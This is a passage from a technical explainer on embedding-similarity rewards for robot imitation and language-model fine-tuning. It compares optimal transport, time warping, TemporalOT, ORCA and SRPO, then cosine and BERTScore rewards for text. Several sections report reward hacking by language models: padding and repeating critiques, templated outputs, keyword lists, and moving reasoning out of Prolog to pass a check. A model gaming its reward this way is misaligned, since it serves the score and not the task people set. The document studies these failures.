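In *Teach a Robot to FISH*, Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) used this reward on three physical robots and nine tasks, including flipping a bagel and inserting a key. For each task, the robots had about a minute of demonstrations (one to three recordings) and at most 20 minutes of practice. They succeeded in 93% of trials on average, with objects or robots in positions that the demonstrations did not cover. Policies that only copied the demonstrations did not exceed 50% on any task.

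However, optimal transport does not account for order. If the agent does C, B, A, the optimal plan pairs C with C, B with B and A with A at zero transport cost, so the reversed rollout gets the same score as the correct one. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a case more likely in practice, in which the demonstrator waits in the first state and then moves to the second. An agent that moves to the second state and then returns to the first gets the same reward.

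Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with a four-fingered robot hand in *See to Touch*. When they matched all the frames, the plan paired early frames of the robot's attempt with late frames of the demonstration, and vice versa. The hand succeeded in 18 of 60 trials across six tasks and never opened a mint box or turned over an eraser. When they matched only the robot's last ten frames with the demonstration's final frame, successes rose to 44 of 60, including seven of ten on the mint box.

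The hand could benefit from throwing away most of the demonstration because it was replaying the demonstrated actions and learning only small corrections to them. Its steps already came in roughly the right order, which isn't true of an agent that learns from scratch. The robots in *Teach a Robot to FISH* also learned corrections to a copying policy, which is probably part of why a reward that ignores order worked so well there.

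Optimal transport also makes the reward for a step depend on what happens later. If the agent does A, B, C, the first frame gets no penalty. If it does A, A, A, there is only one match for three frames. When the match is split equally, each frame gets a penalty of 2/9, including the first, even though the agent's first step was the same. The rewards can therefore be computed only after the rollout ends, and they break the usual assumption in reinforcement learning that the reward for an action depends only on the current state and action. Fu and colleagues expect this to make training less stable.

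The discount factor can also have a large effect. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on the simulated Meta-World tasks, agents trained with plain optimal transport never learned to put a basketball in a hoop with a discount factor of 0.99, but succeeded 76.6% of the time with 0.9. A reward that ignores order gives credit for matching late frames even if the agent has skipped the early steps, and stronger discounting reduces the weight of those later rewards. But lowering the discount factor to 0.9 also reduced success on opening a window from 54.0% to 22.4%.

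### Dynamic time warping

Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, allows differences in speed but not in order. It pairs the first frames of the two sequences, pairs the last frames, and connects them by a path that may wait in either sequence but never goes backwards. The cheapest path follows from

cost(t, j) = d(t, j) + the smallest of cost(t−1, j), cost(t, j−1) and cost(t−1, j−1)

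The three terms correspond to advancing one frame in the agent's rollout only, in the demonstration only, or in both. The reward for each agent frame is minus the sum of its distances to the demonstration frames it is matched with on the path. The reversed rollout C, B, A now receives a penalty of 2, while A, A, B, C receives none for its late start.

The weakness is that the agent loses nothing by waiting. Suppose the rollout lasts 100 steps, and the agent reaches B at step 2 and stays there. The path pairs 98 of those frames with B at no penalty and only the last one with C, so the agent loses 1 in total. Finishing the task at step 3 instead of step 100 earns no extra reward. And if the way from B to C takes four steps through states that lie 0.5 from every demonstration frame, the agent loses 2 by completing the task, which is worse than staying at B. This is similar to lingering near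 the goal under a level reward, except that it can happen at any stage of the task. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, found an agent stuck in this way on a task that required pulling a lever.

A separate task reward can supply the missing incentive. *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics* (2025) trains simulated animals with

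reward = reward for touching the target − α × warping cost

where α is a weight. The warping cost at each step is the lowest cumulative cost of aligning the rollout so far with any point in the expert's trajectory. As the path doesn't have to reach the expert's last frame, stalling costs even less than in the standard version, and the touch reward has to make the agent finish.

Other recent systems use time warping without turning it into a reward, so the alignment doesn't give the agent a score it can raise by waiting. *ReGIL* (2026) aligns the robot's last few frames with a segment of a single demonstration to work out the robot's progress. This helps with back-and-forth motions, which are ambiguous from single frames. *HOST* (2026) uses a learned alignment between a human video and a robot's recording to construct the targets its policy learns to predict. *SURE* uses a smoothed version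 of time warping to compare predicted and demonstrated movements.

### TemporalOT

Fu and colleagues' method, TemporalOT, adds a rough sense of time to optimal transport. An agent frame at step t may be paired only with demonstration frames from t − k to t + k. With k = 0 this is matching by the clock, and with a very large k it is ordinary optimal transport. The researchers used k = 10 for tasks of 125 or 175 steps. They also made the distances less noisy by averaging over three consecutive pairs of frames:

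new d(t, j) = [ d(t, j) + d(t+1, j+1) + d(t+2, j+2) ] / 3

With two demonstration videos per task and no task reward, TemporalOT averaged 61.1% success over nine Meta-World tasks, against 35.5% for the better of the two plain versions. Both changes contributed, though which mattered more depended on the task. TemporalOT reached 97.6% on pushing a bottle with a stick, up from 48.8%, but did worse than plain optimal transport on pushing a small cylinder (8.4% against 14.2%). In failed attempts, the arm often copied the demonstrated motion without touching the object, a limit of the encoder that no matching rule can remove.

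The window assumes that the agent and the demonstrator move at about the same speed. To test this, Fu and colleagues sped up the basketball demonstration by keeping only some of its frames. The success rate was 94.4% at the original speed, 91.8% at double speed, 77.2% at triple speed and 43.8% at quadruple speed. Some of this decline may have occurred because the missing frames showed important moments, such as the grasp.

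Stretching the window corrects for a demonstration that is uniformly too fast or too slow, but not for one that changes speed, because optimal transport still assigns the same amount of the agent's time to every demonstration frame. For example, suppose an agent moves along a line, at most one position per step, and has eight steps to reach position 6. The demonstration speeds up at the end, so its four frames are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 6. Optimal transport still has to assign two of the agent's eight steps to each frame.

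| Agent | Position at each step | Total TemporalOT reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6 | −1.13 |
| Runs out of time | 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 | −0.63 |

The first agent loses reward for moving on early. It is at position 1 when it should still be at 0, at 3 when it should be at 1, and so on. These gaps add up to 9, or 9/8 after weighting. The second agent never reaches the goal, but it matches the first three frames perfectly, and its gaps at the end add up to only 3 + 2 = 5. Plain optimal transport and dynamic time warping also rank the second agent higher here.

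### ORCA

Huey and colleagues designed ORCA, short for "ordered coverage alignment", to reward an agent for visiting every frame of the demonstration in the right order, however long each one takes. It starts by turning each distance into something like a probability that the agent is currently in the state shown in frame j:

P(t, j) = e^(−λ × d(t, j))

where λ sets how quickly the match falls off. It then computes the coverage C(t, j), the extent to which the agent has gone through frames 1 to j in order by step t:

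C(t, j) = the larger of C(t−1, j) and C(t, j−1) × P(t, j)

The first option keeps whatever coverage the agent already had. The second multiplies the coverage of the earlier frames by the current match with frame j. For the first frame, the coverage is simply the best match so far. With N frames in the demonstration, the reward is

r(t) = C(t, N−1) × P(t, N)

so the agent earns a high reward only if it has covered all the earlier frames and is now in the final state. Using the current match with the last frame, and not the best match so far, gives the agent a reason to stay there.

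The example with A, B and C shows how this enforces order. Suppose P is 1 when two states are the same and 0.1 when they differ.

| Rollout | Step | State | Coverage of A | Coverage of A, then B | Match with C | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order | 1 | A | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| | 2 | B | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| | 3 | C | 1 | 1 (kept) | 1 | 1 |
| Reversed | 1 | C | 0.1 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
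| | 2 | B | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | A | 1 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The rewards add up to 1.11 for the right order and 0.03 for the reversed one, whereas optimal transport gave both a perfect score. In the reversed rollout, the agent matches C perfectly at step 1 but has covered almost nothing that should come before it. When it later reaches A, its earlier visit to B doesn't count as coming after A.

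Stalling also lowers the reward. Over five steps, A, B, B, B, B earns 0.41, while A, B, C, C, C earns 3.11. On the line example, with λ = 1, ORCA gives 2.57 to the agent that reaches the goal and 0.23 to the one that runs out of time. Huey and colleagues prove more generally that, of two otherwise identical rollouts, ORCA gives a higher reward to one that has covered the preceding frame, and to one that moves towards the next frame rather than staying put.

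These proofs don't guarantee that the behaviour with the highest reward completes the task, because coverage is a product and partial credit can add up. In the stick-pushing task, the robot has to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. Agents trained on ORCA alone pushed the bottle directly, without picking up the stick. The arm started close enough to the stick to get some coverage of the early frames, and pushing the bottle gave it high coverage of the later ones.

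Huey and colleagues therefore train the agent in two stages. For the first half of training, it learns from TemporalOT, which makes it spend equal time on each part of the demonstration. It then switches to ORCA for the second half. After the first stage, the stick-pushing agent still failed, but it had learned to attempt every step. During the second, it learned to pick up the stick and finish quickly.

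### How the rules compare in practice

Huey and colleagues tested the rules on ten Meta-World tasks, with a single video per task. They made the timing uneven by keeping the first fifth of each video at its original speed and speeding up the rest five to ten times. They also tested four tasks in which a simulated humanoid has to stay upright and move its arms into a given pose. The demonstrations for these tasks were ten frames long, and no real humanoid could follow them at the same pace.

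Each Meta-World score is the number of steps during which the task is complete, divided by the same number for the expert, so an agent that finishes faster than the expert can score above 1. The humanoid scores are the number of successful steps out of 120. "Threshold" is a simple reward that moves on to the next frame once the match with the current one is good enough, much like the soft-ordered checkpoints in the Atari study.

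| Reward | Meta-World, well timed | Meta-World, mistimed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic time warping | 0.21 | 0.01 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.47 | 0.04 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| Threshold | 0.26 | 0.16 | 10.4 |
| ORCA only | 0.33 | 0.49 | 62.7 |
| TemporalOT, then ORCA | 0.57 | 0.50 | 43.3 |

With mistimed videos, ORCA scored 0.50, while TemporalOT, the best frame-matching method, scored 0.11. The crude threshold rule came second at 0.16, which suggests that tracking order matters more than using an elaborate matching algorithm. With well-timed videos, plain optimal transport came fairly close to the two-stage method.

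Pretraining with TemporalOT raised the score from 0.33 to 0.57 on well-timed videos but made almost no difference on mistimed ones. It hurt performance on the humanoid, because the agent spent half of its training on this stage and learned almost nothing. It would be sensible to check after pretraining whether the agent ever succeeds, and to start again with ORCA alone if it doesn't.

The humanoid results are less relevant to self-supervised learning than they look. Off-the-shelf encoders gave rewards too noisy to train on, so the researchers trained a network to predict joint positions from about 9,000 labelled images. They based the reward on distances between its predictions and added a reward for staying upright. All the methods in the table had these advantages, so the comparison is fair, but a plain embedding reward would probably have failed.

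ORCA's scores also varied widely between tasks. On mistimed videos, the two-stage version scored 1.25 on stick-pushing but close to zero on pushing a cylinder, putting a ball in a hoop and inserting a block into a hole. Huey and colleagues attribute the low cylinder score to the encoder, as the object is small. They also note that the distances respond more to the arm's general motion than to details such as whether the gripper lines up with the object, so an agent can cover most frames fairly well without doing the task. The demonstrator had the same simulated body as the agent. A human video could contain frames that a robot can never match, in which case the researchers expect ORCA to fail.

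Liu and colleagues compared these methods with their own time-gap reward, TimeRewarder, while varying the starting positions of the robot and the objects much more than Meta-World normally does. TemporalOT's success rate fell to nearly zero. They attribute the drop to optimal transport relying on the agent and the expert starting from almost the same scene, where similar pixels are enough to align the two. ORCA sometimes did better than ADS, an optimal transport method that adjusts the discount factor during training, but its results depended heavily on the task, and TimeRewarder's were more stable.

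They point to two causes in ORCA's formula. One is that an agent can skip frames without penalty. A skipped frame does still multiply the coverage by its match probability, but this factor can be close to 1 when neighbouring frames look alike. The other is that a product of many factors shrinks as the sequence gets longer. If every frame matches at 0.99, coverage of 100 frames is 0.37, and at 0.95 it is 0.006. Using fewer, more distinct frames from the demonstration would reduce both problems, but could leave out a step that matters.

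### SRPO: comparing whole rollouts

All the rules so far compare individual frames or short groups of frames and then combine the results. *SRPO*, published in November 2025, instead encodes a whole rollout as one embedding, using V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on large amounts of video. The references are the policy's own successful rollouts rather than demonstrations.

1. The policy attempts each task several times, and the simulator reports which attempts succeeded.

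2. V-JEPA 2 embeds every attempt. A clustering algorithm groups the successes, and the centre of each group becomes a reference.

3. For each failed attempt, the system finds the squared distance to the nearest centre and standardises it over all the failed attempts, which gives z.

4. A success scores 1, and a failure scores 0.8 / (1 + e^z).

A failed attempt at the average distance from the successes scores 0.40. An attempt one standard deviation closer scores 0.58, and one a standard deviation farther away scores 0.22. (The published formula lacks the minus sign that makes closer attempts score higher, but the text is clear about the direction.) The policy then learns from how each score compares with the others in a group of eight attempts.

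The grouping handles tasks with more than one solution. If a robot can put away two objects in either order, the successes may form two clusters, and the system compares a failed attempt with the nearer one. ORCA would penalise the order that the demonstrator did not use. However, *SRPO*'s formula does not enforce order, so a rollout with the right steps in the wrong order scores lower only if V-JEPA 2 gives it a different embedding.

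#### Results on LIBERO

The starting policy, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded 48.9% of the time on LIBERO's four groups of simulated tasks. After about 200 training steps with *SRPO*, it succeeded 99.2% of the time. Training took 59 to 103 steps on the three easier groups and 219 on the group with the longest tasks, where success rose from 17.3% to 98.6%.

The embedding reward accounts for only part of this improvement, because *SRPO* also uses a true success signal from the simulator. SimpleVLA-RL, which uses the success signal alone and gives its policy the same kinds of input, reached 96.9% on the same benchmark. The difference was largest on the long tasks, where the success signal alone gives little guidance: *SRPO* reached 98.6% and SimpleVLA-RL 91.7%. *SRPO* also learned faster than the same algorithm with only the success signal. Its contribution is therefore mainly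 to extract information from failed attempts, which all receive the same score from a success signal.

The success signal also limits the damage that a bad embedding can do. No failure can score more than 0.8, so a failed attempt that looks perfect still ranks below every real success. Of the limits the researchers tried, 0.8 worked best, followed by 1.0, which lets a failure score arbitrarily close to a success. A limit of 0, which removes the embedding reward, did worst. But the embedding still determines how failures rank against each other, and the method has no references if the policy never succeeds.

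#### The choice of encoder

*SRPO* compares V-JEPA 2 with raw pixels and with ImageBind, a general-purpose encoder, using 700 successful and 300 failed recordings. The first column below gives the share of steps in successful recordings at which estimated progress rises. The second gives the gap between successes and failures, in standard deviations.

| Encoder | Steps with rising progress | Gap between successes and failures |
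|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 49.8% | 2.1 |
| ImageBind | 83.7% | 18.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 99.2% | 188.8 |

These figures overstate how well the video encoders perform. For a successful recording, the test embeds increasingly long portions of the video and measures their distance to the embedding of the same complete video. The last portion is almost the whole video, so measured progress is bound to end near its maximum. Failures are instead measured against the centres of the successful groups. The pixel method compares single frames with the last frame, which is a harder test. The researchers also selected successful recordings that showed steady progress, without dropped objects or second attempts.

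The training runs are better evidence. With pixels, the policy improved very slowly. With ImageBind, it learned quickly at first but levelled off at a success rate of about 85%, while with V-JEPA 2 it kept improving. All three used the same success signal, so a poor embedding reward can evidently limit a policy's learning even when it can't exceed the reward for success.

Replacing the policy's own successes with 50 fixed expert recordings per task also made training worse. The policy needed about 1.4 times as many steps and ended at a lower success rate, although for most of the training it still did better than with the success signal alone. The researchers tested this on only one group of tasks. They think it happened because the policy discovers new ways to do a task, such as different grasps, and fixed recordings become a poorer standard for judging these as training goes on.

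## Rewarding text by its similarity to a reference answer

The same method works when the agent's output is text. The policy is then a language model, which writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The demonstration is a reference answer written by a person or a stronger model. The policy usually receives its reward once, when the answer is complete.

A reference text differs from a video of someone pouring in one important way. Tokens are a language model's actions, so the demonstration contains every action. Behaviour cloning is therefore always possible, and language-model researchers call it supervised fine-tuning. It minimises

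−Σ over tokens log π(reference token | prompt and earlier reference tokens)

which penalises every wording except the reference. Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, give the example of "automobiles move quickly" and "cars are fast", which mean the same but have no word in common. Suppose the reference is "cars are fast", and the model gives "cars" a probability of 0.1 as the first word and "automobiles" 0.6. The loss on that word is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3, and training reduces it by taking probability away from other words, including "automobiles". An embedding reward can score both sentences highly.

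Embedding rewards are attractive for translations, headlines, explanations and dialogue, where many answers are good and no program can check them. But the model must already write passable answers, or all its attempts will score about equally badly. Researchers therefore often start with a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

### From two texts to a reward

The basic reward is the cosine similarity s between the sentence embeddings of the answer and the reference. Many recent studies maximise it with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) gives the formula:

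advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. As with robots, the scale of the similarity matters mainly when there is a second reward. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) also gives a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer. Explanations tend to have high cosines with each other anyway, so the paper subtracts a baseline from the cosine and multiplies the result by 4. With the same baseline, the rewards for two explanations with cosines of 0.85 and 0.90 then differ by 0.20 instead of 0.05.

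In May 2026, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, combined a threshold with rescaling:

R = (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s is above τ, and 0 otherwise

They set τ to roughly the similarity the model reaches before reinforcement learning. If τ is 0.56, an answer with a similarity of 0.78 gets a reward of 0.5, and one with a similarity of 0.50 gets none. Differences between answers below τ are mostly noise, and this threshold keeps them from affecting training.

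Plashchinsky (2025), in *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)*, raises the cosine to a power instead:

R = max(0, s)^α, with α at least 1

A stronger "parent" model writes the references, so the method needs no human answers. Raising the cosine similarity to a higher power α favours close matches. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 differ by a factor of 1.3, but their fourth powers, 0.66 and 0.24, differ by a factor of 2.7.

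BERTScore, a text metric from 2019, compares tokens instead of whole sentences. A language model gives each token an embedding that depends on its context, and then

recall = average, over the reference's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token of the answer

precision = average, over the answer's tokens, of the highest cosine with any token of the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

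Unlike optimal transport, BERTScore lets any number of tokens match the same one. Word order counts only as far as it affects the embeddings.

Hwang and colleagues use hidden states, the lists of numbers inside a language model from which it predicts the next token. Their reference is the next k tokens of an ordinary document, so nobody has to write it. The reward is

R = (1/k) × Σ over j [ cosine(hidden state of generated token j, hidden state of true token j) ]

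This formula matches tokens by position, like the clock-based rule for video, so one extra word at the start can misalign a good continuation. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) embeds each step of a model's reasoning about a medical image and aligns the steps with a reference more flexibly, using dynamic time warping.

### Results on translation, headlines and short tasks

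Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, then trained the model with the embedding reward on the rest, about 90,000 for translation. They trained the comparison model by supervised fine-tuning on all the same data. In the table, word overlap means BLEU for translation and ROUGE-L for headlines, two standard measures of how much wording an answer shares with the reference. GPT-5.2 judged pairs of answers without information about which model wrote each one.

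| | Embedding reward | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Translation: word overlap | 0.452 | 0.601 |
| Translation: embedding similarity | 0.716 | 0.828 |
| Translation: preferred by the judge | 33.5% | 59.2% |
| Chinese reading test after translation training | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Headlines: word overlap | 0.253 | 0.310 |
| Headlines: embedding similarity | 0.640 | 0.650 |
| Headlines: preferred by the judge | 51.2% | 35.1% |

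Supervised fine-tuning did better than the embedding reward on translation, even on embedding similarity, which the reward measures. The embedding reward did better on headlines, where a good answer can differ more from the reference. After translation training, the model also kept more of its Chinese reading ability with the embedding reward than with supervised fine-tuning. Smaller updates alone could explain this, because reinforcement learning used a learning rate one-fortieth as high and made one pass through the data instead of three.

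Plashchinsky trained two sizes of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, on five short tasks with reference answers from gpt-4o-mini. The baseline gave a reward of 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 for anything else. GPT-2 almost never earned that reward in 100,000 attempts per task, so it had almost nothing to learn from. With PGSRM, the average reward reached 0.7 to 0.8 for giving the opposite of an adjective, 0.6 to 0.8 for copying a sentence, and 0.35 to 0.5 for naming the category of a word.

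These figures are averages of the embedding reward, so they don't measure how often the answers were right. On the fifth task, turning a positive sentence into a negative one, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there while the variety of the model's outputs fell almost to zero. The model may have learned to repeat a stock negative sentence that scores passably for many prompts. Plashchinsky warns that generic or templated answers can exploit the reward this way.

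Hwang and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the reward because it is the only part of their method they changed. They trained two language models designed for long documents, with 0.76 and 1.3 billion parameters, and averaged their scores over 12 long-document tasks.

| Training | 0.76-billion model | 1.3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 13.1 | 14.2 |
| Ordinary next-token prediction | 13.5 | 15.7 |
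| Reward for exactly matching tokens | 16.6 | 16.5 |
| Reward for similar hidden states | 16.9 | 17.0 |

Most of the gain came from training on several tokens at a time, and the similarity reward added only 0.3 to 0.5 points over exact matching. Performance peaked at five generated tokens and fell at seven. The researchers suspect that the reward distinguishes less sharply between longer continuations, which suggests it may work poorly on whole answers.

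### Negations and wrong numbers

The weaknesses of text embeddings are easy to measure without training a policy. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the reference "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a simple negation of it and with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity to the reference. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the reference than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both the same score.

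One of the eight, bge-base-en-v1.5, gave the paraphrase a cosine of 0.88 and the negation 0.96. Putting these values into the formulas above, with τ = 0.8 and α = 4, gives the following rewards:

| Reward | Paraphrase | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Threshold and rescaling | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Fourth power | 0.60 | 0.85 |

All three score the answer that contradicts the reference higher than the paraphrase, and both conversions widen the gap. If GRPO sampled only these two answers, it would make the negation more likely and the paraphrase less likely.

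BERTScore can also score a wrong answer above a correct paraphrase. Suppose the reference is "the drug is safe" and the answer is "the drug is not safe". If identical words have a similarity of 1 and the best match for "not" has a similarity of 0.5, recall is 1, precision is 4.5/5 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.95. The correct answer "this medicine poses no danger" would score only 0.70 if every token's best match had a similarity of 0.7.

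The polar bear example is harder than average. Cao ran the same comparison on a large set of sentence pairs. When people had rated a pair above 0.8 for similarity, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. For looser paraphrases, rated 0.6 to 0.8, the result was close to chance. These are probably more relevant, since a model in training seldom writes a near-perfect paraphrase.

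Embedding similarity can also miss a negation in a long sentence. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a 44-word sentence about research grants had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", but 0.98 with a negated version.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, traces the problem to the way people write. Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, whereas restating it faithfully can replace nearly every word. In Frias's test sentences, word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full restatements. An encoder that is highly sensitive to wording will therefore score the reversals higher. For example, two versions of a longer instruction, one with "administer the study drug" and the other with "withhold the study drug", had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

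Frias also tested software that companies already use. One component was meant to flag changed instructions, using a cosine cut-off of 0.60, but it missed all 56 instructions whose meaning had changed. An automatic answer grader with a threshold of 0.8 accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. Such a grader works like a threshold reward, so a policy trained with it could receive the full reward for many wrong answers.

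The encoders contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the two best encoders ranked a random paraphrase above a random reversal 79% to 90% of the time. However, when an encoder is used as a reward, the word overlap of the answers can't be controlled. Switching the flagging component to one of these encoders didn't help on new sentences. Each condition had only ten pairs, so the percentages are rough.

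Encoders also handle numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 encoders on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. In this example, one investor owns 20% in the right answer and 5% in the wrong one. On average, the encoders placed the right answer closer to the question only 54% of the time.

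An embedding reward has an easier task, because it compares the answer with a reference that contains the right number. An exact copy always scores 1, but a wrong number may lower the score less than a harmless change of wording. In Frias's tests of the flagging component, changed quantities and weakened obligations ("must" to "should") were harder to detect than negations.

### Padding, word lists and repetition

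Training makes answers like these more frequent when they score well. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes earlier failures of this kind, in which language models trained on text metrics learned to produce non-fluent text that maximised the score.

Some formulas reward length directly. If the existing tokens keep their embeddings, appending text to an answer can't lower BERTScore's recall and may raise it by adding better matches. Precision usually falls, which is a good reason to use F1.

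*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person expresses, using a reward that matched its words against a reference list. The reward was not an embedding distance, and synonyms didn't affect it. The model learned to write long lists of emotion words because each additional word might match.

A mere list of keywords could also earn a high embedding reward. An encoder that averages fixed word vectors gives the reference's words a perfect score in any order. Modern encoders are sensitive to order, but all nine configurations in Frias's study separated high from low word overlap almost perfectly, so a list of the right words would probably score well with them too.

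The clearest case of exploitation during training comes from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), which trained a model to compare two answers, write critiques of them and choose the better one. Part of the reward measured how well the critiques matched a human's. Another language model extracted the points from both texts and compared them, so this score was not an embedding distance.

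The researchers first used recall, the share of the human's points that also appeared in the model's critiques. The model responded by writing more and more critiques. Its training reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell. The arithmetic shows why, for a human critique with three points:

| Model's critiques | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points, 2 of them matching | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
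| 12 points, 3 of them matching | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Before training, the best version of recall agreed with human labels on 49 critiques 94% of the time, more than any other measure the researchers tried. But those critiques came from models that had not yet been trained on recall, so few of them would have been padded to exploit it.

Switching to F1 solved the first problem, but late in a long training run the model began repeating identical critiques. Its output became far too long, and the reward for critiques kept rising while its choices between the two answers got worse. Repetition raises precision if the scoring model counts every copy of a good point as another match.

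### Length limits, thresholds and second rewards

*AffectGPT-RL* multiplies its reward by a length penalty whenever the answer contains more words than the reference. Its researchers propose three formulas, where n is the number of words in the answer and m the number in the reference:

| Penalty | With m = 3 and n = 12 |
|---|---|
| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.10 |
| m / n | 0.25 |
| log m / log n | 0.44 |

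The first is very strict, because a single extra word halves the reward. Length limits can also do harm when the model isn't padding its answers. Zhang and colleagues found that a length limit did not improve their translations and lowered the score on the Chinese reading test by about 2 points.

Wang and colleagues handled repetition by instructing the scoring model to check for it first. Their reward also has a threshold and depends on the choice being right:

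- −1 if the output has the wrong format
- 0 if the model chooses the worse answer
- 1 if it chooses the better answer
- 1 + λ if it chooses the better answer and its critiques have an F1 above 0.5

where λ is between 0 and 1. Adding matching points no longer pays once F1 passes 0.5, and no amount of similarity can make up for a wrong choice.

A second reward can also target an error that the encoder is known to miss. Zhang and colleagues used a multilingual encoder, which gives a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. The model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in one answer, so they added a reward of 1 for keeping to one script. In a variant that also rewarded BLEU, removing this reward for a single script lowered the similarity from 0.62 to 0.23.

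For negation, the obvious addition is a model trained to recognise contradictions. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) computes

S = α × similarity + (1 − α) × [β × consistency + (1 − β) × entity overlap]

and pays +1 if S exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. Consistency comes from the contradiction model, and entity overlap measures whether both texts name the same things. Suppose α and β are 0.5, both polar bear sentences have an entity overlap of 1, and consistency is 1 for the paraphrase and 0 for the negation. The paraphrase then scores 0.94 and the negation 0.73, so any threshold between these values gives the right result.

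This depends on the contradiction model being accurate. Frias tried one as a replacement for cosine similarity. It separated faithful from altered instructions well on the first set of sentences (0.83, where 0.5 is chance), but barely did so on a set written in a separate session (0.53).

The balance between the rewards matters too. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to speak as a film character while watching a scene. They rewarded the BERTScore F1 between the model's line and a reference line, as well as the output format, agreement with the video and useful reasoning. An AI judge scored the full method 73.1 out of 100, compared with 69.8 after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the weight of BERTScore from 1 to 1.2 and kept the others at 1, the score for fitting the character to the situation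 fell from 70.5 to 67.3, and the other scores fell too. They suspect the model concentrated on surface similarity, but these appear to be single runs, so chance may have contributed.

### Exact checks and judging models

When a program can check the answer, adding similarity to the reward often lowers accuracy. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice medical questions. It reached 70.2% accuracy when rewarded only for choosing the correct option. Adding a reward for word overlap with an expert model's reasoning reduced this to 65.8%, barely above the 65.0% it had before training. Accuracy was also lower with the added reward on two smaller training sets. The researchers attributed the drop to the model copying the style of the reasoning without its logic. This could also happen with a reward based on embeddings, although word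 overlap is a cruder measure of similarity.

*Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2025) tested embedding similarity as part of the reward for a model that solved school mathematics problems by writing programs in the logic language Prolog. The model was most accurate when the reward covered only correctness, syntax and format. Versions that added embedding similarity to a reference program, along with other terms, were less accurate. However, the model exploited the exact check of correctness by doing most of the reasoning in ordinary language and using Prolog only for the last calculation, which defeated the purpose of having a program that people could audit. Models rewarded for the structure of the program wrote more complete programs but were somewhat less accurate.

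For open-ended text, the main alternative to a similarity score is a language model judge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) compares the two for reconstructing a text from a language model's internal activity. The researchers trained a model on pairs of better and worse reconstructions, chosen by either BERTScore or a judge. Training on BERTScore's choices left the model's BERTScore almost unchanged and slightly reduced how much of the gist and detail it recovered. Training on the judge's choices substantially improved recovery of both, even though BERTScore fell.

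A language model acting as a judge still benefits from a reference. In Wang and colleagues' test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time when it assessed a critique directly, and 92% of the time when it compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, using F1. GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 49% to 86%. If reference answers are already available, it is therefore probably better to keep them and have a language model make the comparison, provided the cost of running it on every training answer is acceptable.

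## How policies exploit an embedding reward

A failure can score well when the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding as a success. Examples include a plug held just outside its socket, a drawer closed without the cup in it, and a sentence with "not" added.

### Lost details and unfamiliar states

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe scoring as lossy compression, in which different behaviours can receive the same score. If a success and a failure score the same, the reward does not steer the policy towards the success.

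Distances are also less reliable in states that nobody recorded, such as those where the gripper blocks the camera or wedges the object against a wall. Some of these states will score too low and others too high. The policy soon stops visiting the states that score too low and visits those that score too high more often, so the errors don't cancel out. An encoder's average error on recorded attempts therefore tends to underestimate its error on a policy trained on its reward.

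### The exponential reweighting rule

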